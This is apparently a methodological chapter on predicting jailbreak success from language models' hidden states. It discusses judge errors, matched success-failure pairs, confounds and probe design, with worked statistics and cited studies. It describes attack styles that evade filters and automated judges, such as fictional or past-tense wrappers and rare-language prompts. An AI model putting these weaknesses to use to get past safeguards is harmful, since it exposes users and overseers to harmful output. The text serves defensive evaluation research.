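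The choice of label caused a practical problem when the researchers used the harmfulness score as a filter. They set the threshold to block 5% of harmless requests, and the filter blocked 5.7% in a check. It stopped 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway but only 14.8% of those that succeeded, so 23 of the 27 successful attacks got through. The success rate was 27% among all attacks and 35% among those the filter admitted.

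That rise makes the filter look worse than it was. The number of successful attacks that got through fell from 27 to 23, and the filter removed about 2.6 times as many as random blocking would have if it blocked the same share of harmless requests. The paper attributes only 24% of the leakage to the reversed ranking. Another 53% came from harmful requests that the filter would have missed even without a wrapper, and the rest came from the general drop in scores after wrapping.

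It is uncertain how far the reversal generalises. On Mistral, the AUROC was 0.491 using Llama's scores and 0.470 using Mistral's own. Mistral complied with 68% of the plain requests and 70% of the wrapped ones, so wrapping had almost no effect and the test provides little evidence about attacks. The reversal was stronger on Qwen, but there were only ten successes. The researchers also tried seven stronger attack methods on Llama. Across 23 combinations of score source, target, attack and judge, the AUROC interval was entirely below chance in 12 and entirely above chance in none. However, all 23 use the same pool of 200 goals, and the researchers estimate that they amount to about 2.5 independent tests.

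The paper hypothesizes that the features that track harmful intent are separate from the processes that govern compliance, but it included no intervention that could identify the pathway. The matched experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a score can detect harmful requests well and still rank successful attacks below failed ones.

### How judges err

All of these figures depend on an automated judge, and judges make mistakes in both directions. They sometimes count refusals as successes. Davis and colleagues show a reply to the detergent request that warns parents to keep the packets away from children. A judge that searches for stock refusal phrases counts this reply as a success because it contains none. In another example, a user asks how to mine cryptocurrency on other people's hacked devices, and the model explains how to respond if one's own wallet has been compromised. The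 reply opens agreeably and stays near the topic, and a language-model judge counted it as a success.

A detailed scoring guide doesn't prevent such errors. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* used one with its third judge, Gemma 2 9B, which marked about 30% of outright refusals as successes. It gave 0.875 out of 1 to a reply that plainly declined to write a sexist email. The paper reports this judge's labels but excludes them from its conclusions.

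Vague answers and disclaimers produce the opposite mistake. In Bin Safi's study, Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of 900 replies from Gemma 3 12B as harmful compliance, while the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 128 that way. The two judges still agreed on 78.0% of the replies. Gemini labelled 71.6% of the replies as refusals, so a judge that always answered "refusal" would have agreed with it almost as often. Three other small judges also labelled as evasive most of the replies that Gemini called compliant.

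The likely reason is that the scoring guide described evasion as deflecting into fiction, role-play, general overviews or disclaimers without harmful detail, and several attack methods produce harmful answers in exactly those styles. For attacks that put the request in the past tense, Gemini judged 63 replies compliant, and Llama 3.1 8B judged none of those 63 compliant. Bin Safi didn't test this explanation by changing the judges' instructions. Human readers labelled a sample of replies and found about 28% compliant after weighting, while Gemini found 15% on the same items. This suggests that Gemini, the reference judge, probably undercounted too, though the sample was small.

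Errors like these can create differences between models or attack methods that do not exist. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$E[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two target models that both comply half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes mostly false positives on one model and mostly false negatives on the other.

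A probe inherits these errors through its labels. Suppose first that the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the probe's score once the true outcome is fixed. Let $a$ be the share of labelled successes that are real and $b$ the share of labelled failures that are really successes. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (a-b)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$, random mistakes by the judge lower a probe's measured AUROC from a true value of 0.90 to 0.78. Mistakes that depend on the attack method can instead inflate a bad probe's score. For example, if the judge overlooks harmful answers told as fiction, a probe can score well by recognising fictional wrappers, even if it detects nothing about compliance.

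Repeated sampling also makes false positives more likely, because each extra reply gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless one. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with the judge on only 1,437. In one comparison, an attack that samples many slightly altered copies of a prompt had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

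### Checking the labels

One check is to have a second judge label the same replies. The two should be independent of each other, and neither should have guided the attack. Llama Guard helped steer several of the searches in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, so it cannot serve as an independent judge of those results. For the 100 wrapped requests on Llama, the researchers brought in Qwen3 14B, which found 14 successes, all of them among Llama Guard's 27. The judges therefore agreed on 87% of the replies. Two judges with those success rates would agree on about 67% by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

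$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.87 - 0.67}{1 - 0.67} \approx 0.61$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the stronger attacks, kappa was only about 0.3 across all three judges, including the faulty third one.

The reversed ranking held when the judge changed, with an AUROC of 0.220 under both judges. The AUROC of the classifier trained on outcomes fell from 0.930 to 0.883, and with only 14 successes the researchers could no longer tell whether it predicted anything beyond the success rate of each kind of wrapper. The evidence that success can be predicted for individual requests therefore depends on Llama Guard's judgments alone.

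Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its judges almost all agreed with each other but consistently contradicted human readers. The measured success rate can also depend heavily on which judge is used. When Davis and colleagues gave three language models identical instructions, the reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. Their alternative method asks a model to infer, from the reply alone, what request it would answer, and then tests whether that guess is closer to the original request than similar decoy requests are. This narrowed the range to 12 percentage points but missed some real successes.

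Sampling several replies per prompt shows whether the result depends on the particular reply that was scored. For the harmfulness score on Llama, the AUROC was 0.252 when success meant at least one harmful answer in five, 0.202 when it meant a majority, and 0.206 when it meant the estimated probability of success. The greedy reply gave 0.220, which is within this range. When a study counts any success among many tries, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first, which may be a false positive.

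Neither of these checks replaces human readers, and the result of a human audit depends heavily on which replies the readers see. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3 with a human consensus on 97 replies and found 94.8% agreement, with a kappa of 0.90. All five errors were harmless replies that the judge counted as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested the same judge and three others and found that they performed close to chance on average. In that study, people read only replies that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals, so the result shows how the judges handle doubtful replies rather than their accuracy on a whole dataset. *MultiBreak* (2026), which tests attacks spread over several conversation turns, also found that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while a GPT judge made fewer such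 errors but agreed less with people overall.

An audit for a probing study should sample both labelled successes and labelled failures for every attack method and target model, because a sample of only labelled successes would leave out the successes that the judge missed. The human readers who check the labels should not know the judge's verdict or the probe's score. A graded scale helps with partial answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used five levels, from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counted partial compliance with caveats as harmful. Some replies will remain ambiguous. Bin Safi's human readers agreed with Gemini less than half the time on the replies it had called evasive.

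*Measuring the Wrong Thing* did not include a human audit. Its two main judges disagreed on 13 of the 100 wrapped replies from Llama, and reading those 13 would help show whether the model produced 27 harmful answers or closer to 14.

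## Building matched pairs of successful and failed attacks

Successful attacks tend to involve easier requests and stronger attack methods than failed ones, so even with accurate labels, a probe can score well by detecting either difference.

Suppose a researcher tries two attack methods 100 times each. Method A succeeds 60 times and method B succeeds 5 times. The probe has learned only to tell the methods apart, so it gives every A attempt a score of 1 and every B attempt a score of 0. The 65 successes and 135 failures make 8,775 success-failure pairs:

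| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 5,700 | 5,700 |
| A | A | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| B | B | 475 | 237.5 |
| B | A | 200 | 0 |

The total is 7,137.5 points out of 8,775, an AUROC of 0.81. Within method A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 and the probe does no better than chance at predicting which attempts will succeed. The same is true of method B.

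Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a study of mathematical reasoning, writes the general relationship as

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of success-failure pairs in which both attempts come from the same group. In the example the groups are methods, $\lambda$ is 0.33, and the AUROC between methods is 0.97. The groups can also be requests. If a study tries each request only once, $\lambda$ is zero, and even a perfect pooled score can't show that the probe distinguishes a successful attempt from a failed one on the same request.

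Matched pairs address this problem. Each pair consists of one successful and one failed attempt that share everything the design can hold fixed.

### A procedure for building pairs

1. Fix the target model, the decoding settings and the judge. Choose the requests and remove near-duplicates.
2. Attack each request with several variants of one method, and sample several replies to each variant.
3. Drop borderline cases.
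4. Pair a success with a failure on the same request, and take a similar number of pairs from each request.
5. Assign whole requests to the training or test set before training a probe or choosing a layer. Every version of a request goes on the same side.

With ten replies per prompt, the borderline prompts to drop could be those with three to seven successes. A prompt with a true success rate of 50% would then count as a success only 5.5% of the time. Replies on which two judges disagree should also be dropped, because an inconsistent judge can create a pair from replies that don't actually differ. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four small models under 20 sampling settings. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but for 9 of those requests the judge labeled the identical replies differently.

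Dropping borderline cases makes the remaining successful and failed attacks easier to tell apart, so a probe's score on them will probably overstate how well it would do on ordinary attempts. A study should also report the probe's score on the dropped cases.

Splitting by request matters because matched attempts are near-copies of each other. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trained a probe to predict which of two replies people preferred. Each pair of replies gave two rows of data, one the exact negative of the other. The probe was 84.5% accurate when the researchers split the data by row, but only 56.5% to 60.6% when they split it by pair. Accuracy was higher with the row split because a linear probe that has learned one row will usually get its negative right.

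Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used near-identical examples with opposite labels, much like matched jailbreak attempts. A random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far worse than guessing. Splitting by example instead raised it to 0.56.

Exact duplicates can also inflate AUROCs. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) got AUROCs near 1.0 in a control experiment with no real signal to detect, because the training and test sets contained duplicate hidden states. Averaging over short or templated replies can produce such duplicates. Jailbreak studies that average over the reply could easily have this problem, because refusals are often short and formulaic.

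Leakage doesn't always change the result, but the only way to find out is to run a grouped split, which keeps all variants of a problem together. When *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) did this, the AUROC of its error-detecting probes changed by no more than 0.003 in any of five models.

### Four designs and their confounds

| Design | What can still separate success from failure |
| --- | --- |
| Plain and attacked versions of one request | The presence of the attack |
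| Two variants of one attack method on one request | The wording and length of the variants |
| Repeated replies to one prompt | Nothing before the reply starts; after that, the text already written |
| One attack on one request under different system prompts | The wording of the system prompt |

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* used plain and attacked versions of each request. This works well for measuring how an attack changes a signal but poorly for building success-failure pairs, because in most pairs the plain version fails and the attacked version succeeds. A probe that only detects attacks would therefore rank nearly every pair correctly. Adding attacked versions that failed breaks the link between attack and success, but those usually come from other requests, so differences between requests become a confound again.

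Pairing two different methods on one request has the same weakness. Suppose methods A and B from the earlier example target the same 100 requests. Only A succeeds on 57, only B on 2, both on 3 and neither on 38. This gives 59 matched pairs, and the probe that recognises only the method ranks 57 of them (97%) correctly. In this example, matching on the request makes the confound worse than it was in the pooled data.

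Two variants of the same method are a closer match. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), for example, used 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks matched by instruction. The two texts in a pair still differ, and may differ systematically. If an automated search stops at its first success, the successful variant is always the last one, so a probe could learn whatever changes during the search. Generating the variants independently avoids this.

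Repeated sampling keeps the entire prompt fixed, so the hidden states before generation are also identical. A probe of those states ranks the pairs at exactly 0.5, which is chance, so this design can reveal only signals that arise during generation. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) sampled 100 replies from each of three models to a single request in a role-play wrapper. In some of the models, a linear probe could predict the outcome from hidden states during the reply. The result was much weaker for Mistral 7B, but its outcomes were also unbalanced.

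A probe applied after a reply has begun may only be detecting a refusal already in the text. A fair comparison is a text classifier given the same partial reply. Sampling a single prompt many times provides little evidence about other prompts.

Two attempts can use the same request and attack, word for word, with different system prompts. Their hidden states before generation will differ, so a probe on those states can distinguish the attempts. But some system prompts make attacks succeed more often in general, so the probe may detect only which system prompt is present.

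### Testing whether a probe ranks pairs correctly

The simplest statistic is the share of pairs in which the successful attack has the higher score, with ties counting half. With one pair per request and $n$ requests, guessing gives 50% with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. That is five percentage points for 100 pairs, so a probe must rank about 60 correctly to make chance an unlikely explanation.

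Some requests produce many successes and failures. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, weight each group by its number of success-failure pairs:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \sum_u w_u\,\mathrm{AUROC}_u$$

Here $\mathrm{AUROC}_u$ is the score within group $u$, and $w_u$ is that group's share of all within-group pairs of one success and one failure. A group's number of pairs is its successes multiplied by its failures, so a request with five successes and five failures counts for 25 pairs, and one with a single success and nine failures counts for 9. The unweighted average is also worth computing, in case a few requests dominate the weighted one.

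A permutation test shuffles the labels many times and checks how often the shuffled data give a score at least as high as the real one. The hypothesis being tested depends on how the researcher shuffles. In the two-method example, shuffling across all 200 attempts breaks the link between method and outcome, so the AUROC falls to about 0.5 and the real value of 0.81 looks highly significant. Shuffling within each method leaves 60 successes for A and 5 for B, so the AUROC is 0.81 every time, and the test correctly gives no evidence that the signal predicts success beyond identifying the method. The equivalent of this second shuffle for matched pairs is to decide at random, for each pair, whether to swap its two labels.

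*The Model's Tell* (2026), which predicts whether attacks will make a model leak confidential context, retrained its probes on labels shuffled across all samples. For system prompt leakage, the AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.52, even on new content and new attacks. This is good evidence against a faulty pipeline or simple memorisation, but the probes trained on the real labels could still be recognising types of attack.

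Baselines help with that. One predicts success from the name of the attack method, and another from the words of the prompt. Each outcome needs its own comparison, because the gain from hidden states can differ between outcomes. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved accuracy by at most about three percentage points over the best prompt-based baseline when the label was whether an answer was correct. They added 7.4 points over a classifier based on word frequencies when the label was whether the model refused or made something up.

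Using a request's success rate as a baseline can be misleading. Researchers often leave out the attempt they are scoring, so that its own outcome can't help predict it. If six of ten attempts succeed, each success then gets a score of 5/9 and each failure a score of 6/9. Bulut notes that this ranks every failure above every success on the same request, which gives a within-request AUROC of zero. The proper reference value is still 0.5.

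McNemar's test can compare a probe with a baseline on the same attempts. It ignores the attempts that both classify correctly or both get wrong. If only the probe is right on $b$ attempts and only the baseline is right on $c$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

With $b = 30$ and $c = 14$, the test statistic is 5.8, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The same test can compare two attack methods, A and B. Only A succeeded on 57 requests and only B succeeded on 2, which gives a statistic of 51.3. This confirms that A is the better attack, but it does not measure anything about hidden states.

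McNemar's test assumes independent attempts, and several attempts on one request are not independent. If every request has $m$ attempts and a share $\rho$ of the variance in outcomes lies between requests, the effective number of independent attempts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated that about 70% of the variance in one dataset of agent runs lay between groups. If the same share lies between requests, 300 attempts on 50 requests estimate the average success rate as precisely as 67 independent attempts would, and 1,000 attempts on ten requests only as precisely as 14. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole requests. For ranking within requests, the number of requests with both outcomes matters most.

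### Task difficulty and the failure of individual runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Developers want to know early whether a run will fail so that they can stop it, and the reported AUROCs of published predictors range from 0.85 to 0.94. The researchers used datasets in which the same model attempted the same task several times.

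On 80,036 runs of a coding agent, a score based only on how often the model failed each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but was at chance level (0.500) within tasks. A predictor that used the first five turns of a run reached 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within tasks. Across the datasets, fewer than 0.07% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC compared runs of the same task by the same model, so within-task performance barely affected it.

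They also trained linear probes on the hidden states of two open models, each of which had attempted 500 tasks ten times. In cross-validation, they kept all attempts at a task on the same side of each split. The average within-task AUROC was near chance, at 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. A feature that encoded the true outcome scored 1.000 in the same pipeline, so the pipeline could detect a signal if the features contained one. For one of the models, three simple measures of run length beat the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09 when attempts at different tasks were pooled, but these measures were also near chance within tasks.

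Hidden states may still contain some information about individual runs despite these results. The model with the smaller usable sample had 142 tasks with both outcomes, enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more but not one of 0.53. Predictors based on observable behaviour also improved as runs progressed. Among 63,657 runs of at least ten turns, their within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

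Bulut found the same gap in a model solving maths problems. After four tokens of reasoning, a hidden-state probe predicted correctness with a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to a published result. When comparing attempts at the same problem, it scored 0.496, which is about chance. A probe trained after subtracting each problem's average hidden state did slightly better, reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of this within-problem signal came from three of the 22 problems tested, and in two of those the failed attempts were far shorter than the successful ones.

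Neither study involved jailbreaks, and accuracy on same-question pairs does not always drop to chance, since Kirin's probe for logic puzzles ranked 74% of them correctly. But a probe can clearly reach a pooled AUROC above 0.9 with no information about the individual attempt. The request could affect a jailbreak probe's score in the same way that the task affected scores in these studies.

### A jailbreak probe tested across system prompts

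Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested how much ordinary system prompts affect jailbreaks. They generated each attack without a system prompt, then reused the same text with five system prompts describing personality traits, such as openness or agreeableness. In the most extreme case, the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%.

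The probing experiment used Llama 2 13B, one attack method and 50 requests. Running each request under six conditions (the five personalities and no system prompt) gave 300 attempts, with success rates from 6% under the agreeable personality to 38% under the open one. The model used greedy decoding, so the outcomes did not depend on random sampling. Logistic-regression probes at the last token of the prompt predicted success with AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976 in the three layers tested.

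The design suits matched comparisons, but the published AUROC isn't based on them. Park and colleagues describe five-fold stratified cross-validation, which gives each fold a similar share of successes. They don't mention keeping all six versions of a request in the same fold, and they report no within-request score. If they assigned attempts to folds without regard to the request, an attempt in the test set had on average four of its five counterparts in the training set.

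The published success rates imply 56 successes and 244 failures. A score based only on the system prompt would have an AUROC of 0.67, so the system prompt alone can't explain the result. A score based only on each request's success rate could reach 0.97 if the requests that succeed under stricter system prompts also succeed under all the more permissive ones. In that case, adding a term for the system prompt would separate the outcomes perfectly. The rates aren't enough to determine how much the vulnerable requests overlapped across system prompts, so this is an upper limit. Still, an AUROC of 0.976 is compatible with a probe that only recognises familiar requests and system prompts.

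Park and colleagues also tested the probe on 15 new system prompts that users had shared online, such as instructions to act as a tutor or a data analyst. The AUROC was 0.890, which suggests that the probe doesn't depend entirely on the five personality descriptions. But the test used the same 50 requests, so anything the probe had learned about them could carry over.

*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) identified this weakness in its own transfer test. A probe trained on plain-text prompts reached an AUROC of 0.985 on encoded versions of the same prompts, partly because it had seen those prompts in training. The researchers then trained on half of the prompts and tested on encoded versions of the other half, over 200 random splits. Because halving the data could itself weaken a probe, they also compared seen and unseen prompts at the same training size.

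The other main finding was that a system prompt's average probe score correlated closely with its success rate (r = 0.94). Park and colleagues point out that they never trained the probe to predict those rates, but the rates are averages of the labels they did train it on. A probe that can detect the system prompt would therefore produce much of this correlation anyway.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly detect features of a particular family of prompts, and they make no causal claim. Their data could support a stricter test. Of the 50 requests, 19 succeeded under the open personality and three under the agreeable one, so at least 16 had both outcomes. A new analysis could split the data by request, rank successes against failures within each request, and compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the system prompt. With so few requests, though, the estimate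 would be imprecise.

### What matching leaves out

Matched pairs can be built only where the outcome varies. In Larsen's study, 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label across the 20 sampling settings, with partial compliance as a separate label. With only two labels, the average was 11% or 18%, depending on whether partial compliance counted as compliance or refusal. These were plain requests, so the share may be quite different for attacks.

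Outcomes vary more for some kinds of request than for others. Larsen classified 89% of 112 copyright requests as unstable, but none of 15 requests about self-harm. In a larger test of Llama 2 7B, Park and colleagues found that 67% of requests for terrorist content failed under all six conditions, compared with 12% of requests for malicious software. A set of matched pairs could therefore contain very few of the most serious requests, and a signal that separates successes from failures on borderline requests may be irrelevant to requests that a model always refuses.

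The target model matters too. Across 17 agent models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were generally harder to predict within tasks for more capable models. The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, a signal found in a small model that fails often may be hard to find in a stronger one.

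Sampling each prompt more times yields more prompts with both successes and failures. If a prompt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of seeing at least one success and one failure in $r$ attempts is $1-q^r-(1-q)^r$. For a prompt that succeeds 2% of the time, this chance is 18% with ten attempts and 87% with 100. But 100 attempts would yield only about two real successes, and a judge that wrongly flags 2% of failures would add about two false ones. About half of the resulting pairs would compare one failure with another, so people should read the responses flagged as successes before anyone trains a probe on them.

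## Training linear and nonlinear probes on attack outcomes

Once the attempts have labels, a researcher chooses which hidden state the probe reads and how flexible the probe can be. Both choices affect the probe's accuracy and how to interpret a high accuracy. Kirch and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes on the same outcomes and then used both types to steer the models, so their study is a good test of what the extra flexibility of nonlinear probes adds.

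### Which hidden state to read

A prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers has 3,200 hidden states. Researchers usually probe the last token, because its hidden state can draw on everything before it. The exact position matters, since Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states mostly encode harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the markers that follow it. Kirch and colleagues describe their position as both the last token of the instruction and the final token of the prompt, so they could have used either.

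A probe on the last token can also miss information in earlier tokens. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained last-token probes on plain harmful and benign prompts, then tested them on harmful requests with and without a jailbreak template. With the template, detection fell from 95.0% to 72.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 94.6% to 86.9% on Mistral 7B, and from 95.0% to 63.6% on OLMo3 7B. In all 279 missed jailbreaks where Doda located the original request, the same probe detected it at the request's own tokens.

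Doda tried taking the highest score over all tokens, which flagged every jailbreak but also every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A high score somewhere in a prompt is therefore weak evidence of a jailbreak. A model of how the hidden states change over the user's message caught 97% to 98% of jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless prompts, while the last-token probes flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless prompts. All of these probes detect harmfulness, so the results don't show which position best predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed.

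Pooling combines several hidden states into one vector or score. Averaging over tokens dilutes a signal that is present in only a few of them. For example, a signal in 5 of 100 tokens shrinks to a twentieth of its size. Kirch and colleagues averaged over layers. Each layer adds its output to the previous hidden state, so hidden states tend to grow with depth, and the later layers probably dominate such an average.

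A probe can also give each layer its own weights. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a defence against jailbreaks, used this kind of probe to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the probe performed worse with fewer layers. It takes little compute to run, but on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state it has about 188,000 weights to fit, and few jailbreak studies have that many attempts.

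When a researcher tries many positions and layers, the best probe can look accurate by chance. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts whether a model will solve a task, trains a separate probe for each combination of layer and position after the instruction. With 32 layers and 5 positions, there would be 160 probes. If none of them had any real signal and each was tested on 200 attempts, the best would still be about 59% accurate, assuming independent results. The researcher should therefore choose the position and layer on validation data and report the accuracy on attempts not used to make that choice.

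### Balancing successes and failures

In the data from Kirch and colleagues, the median success rate across attack methods ranged from about 2% to 26%, depending on the model, so a probe could be very accurate on most models by always predicting failure. They avoided this by making half of the examples successful attacks.

Balancing changes the meaning of the probe's score. If attacks succeed at a rate $\pi$ outside the balanced dataset, a score of $\hat p$ corresponds to a probability $\hat p'$ given by

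$$\frac{\hat p'}{1-\hat p'} = \frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

When 4% of attacks succeed, a probe score of 0.9 means a 27% chance of success, and a score of 0.5 means a 4% chance. Adjusting the scores for this success rate leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Balancing successes and failures across the whole dataset doesn't balance them within each attack method. Suppose that method A succeeds on 90 of 300 requests and method B on 6 of 300. To match the 96 successes, the researcher randomly keeps 96 of the 504 failures, about 40 from A and 56 from B. A rule that predicts success for A and failure for B would then classify about 146 of the 192 attempts correctly, or 76%. Keeping equal numbers of successes and failures within each method would reduce the rule's accuracy to 50%.

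### What a nonlinear probe can learn

A logistic probe uses a single weighted sum of the hidden state, $w\cdot h + b$. A network with one hidden layer first computes several weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and then combines them:

$$ \hat p_{\text{MLP}} = \sigma\big(v\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + c) + b\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $h$ has $d$ numbers and the hidden layer has $k$ units, $W$ has $k \times d$ weights. Kirch and colleagues used 8 units, which gives the network 32,785 parameters on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 4,097 for the logistic probe.

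The classic problem that only the network can solve is exclusive or. Suppose an attack uses a rare language for the request ($x_1 = 1$), for the story around it ($x_2 = 1$), for both or for neither. The model refuses if neither is in the rare language and can't follow the prompt if both are, so the attack succeeds only when exactly one is. Take a small network with hidden units $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+1)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$:

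| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Outcome | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_1 - 2z_2 - 1.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | failure | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | success | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | success | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | failure | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |

The network's score is positive for both successes and negative for both failures. A linear probe gives the successes scores of $w_1+b$ and $w_2+b$, and the failures scores of $b$ and $w_1+w_2+b$. The two pairs have the same average score, so no weights can put both successes above both failures. If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe gets at most 75% accuracy, and its AUROC is 0.5 for any weights.

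This example omits the nonlinear layers of a real model, and one of those layers may already have computed whether exactly one part is in the rare language. If so, a linear probe can read the result directly. If no layer has combined the two facts, the nonlinear probe can still combine them and predict success from a quantity that the model never computed.

The extra flexibility often adds little. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found marginal or no improvement from nonlinear probes when models answered under standard decoding. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which reasons at length before answering. In its high-effort setting, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.76 on one measure of success. Doda used linear probes with a narrow middle layer and widened that layer from 64 units to 1,024. Jailbreak detection rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, barely changed on Mistral, and fell from 63.6% to 55.7%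 on OLMo3.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a theoretical worst case, in which the trigger for a hidden behaviour approximates a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient procedure can tell from random ones. A neural network could then memorise the training examples perfectly and still do no better than chance on new inputs. Jailbreak success is clearly more predictable than that, but the worst case shows that a perfect fit to the training data is not evidence of a signal.

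### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe may score well even when the model has no representation of the answer, because the probe can learn the task from the hidden states and its training labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve the control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels.

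| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the random one, so its small advantage may come from memorisation. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, didn't reduce memorisation, but using only 10 hidden units, training on fewer examples or penalising large weights did. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a two-layer network was still slightly more accurate than the simplest probe (92.8% against 91.0%) after the researchers tuned both for selectivity, so some of that information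 was probably nonlinear.

Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A jailbreak probe could likewise do best at a particular layer because the attack method is easiest to recognise there.

The random labels must follow a structure present in both the training and test data. Shuffling labels across all examples, as in *The Model's Tell*, can expose a leak but not a probe that recognises groups of examples. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran a check of this kind on models that perform formal tasks. On parity, where chance is 50%, mean control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%.

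*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a design that would also suit jailbreaks. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control for this gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the second control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B.

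For jailbreaks, the researcher would assign a random label to each attack method instead of each position, then train the same probe to predict these labels. A high score would show that the probe can identify the attack method. It could then use the method to help predict the real labels whenever success rates differ between methods.

However, a high control score needs careful interpretation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a model's representations can contain what a control task requires even when the labels are random. Its own probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection applies strongly to jailbreaks, where even a small linear probe might easily learn a method-identity control from traces of the attack in the hidden state. A high control score would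 then show that a shortcut was available, but only a comparison within methods can show how much of the real score depends on it.

### Predicting success across 35 attack methods

Kirch and colleagues gave each model 300 harmful requests, both in plain form and with each of 35 attack methods, for a total of 10,800 attempts per model. The five models were Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. An automated judge from the HarmBench benchmark labelled the replies. Besides the logistic probe and the 8-unit network, the researchers trained a small transformer as a third probe. They used 80% of the balanced data for training and the rest for testing, and both parts included every attack method.

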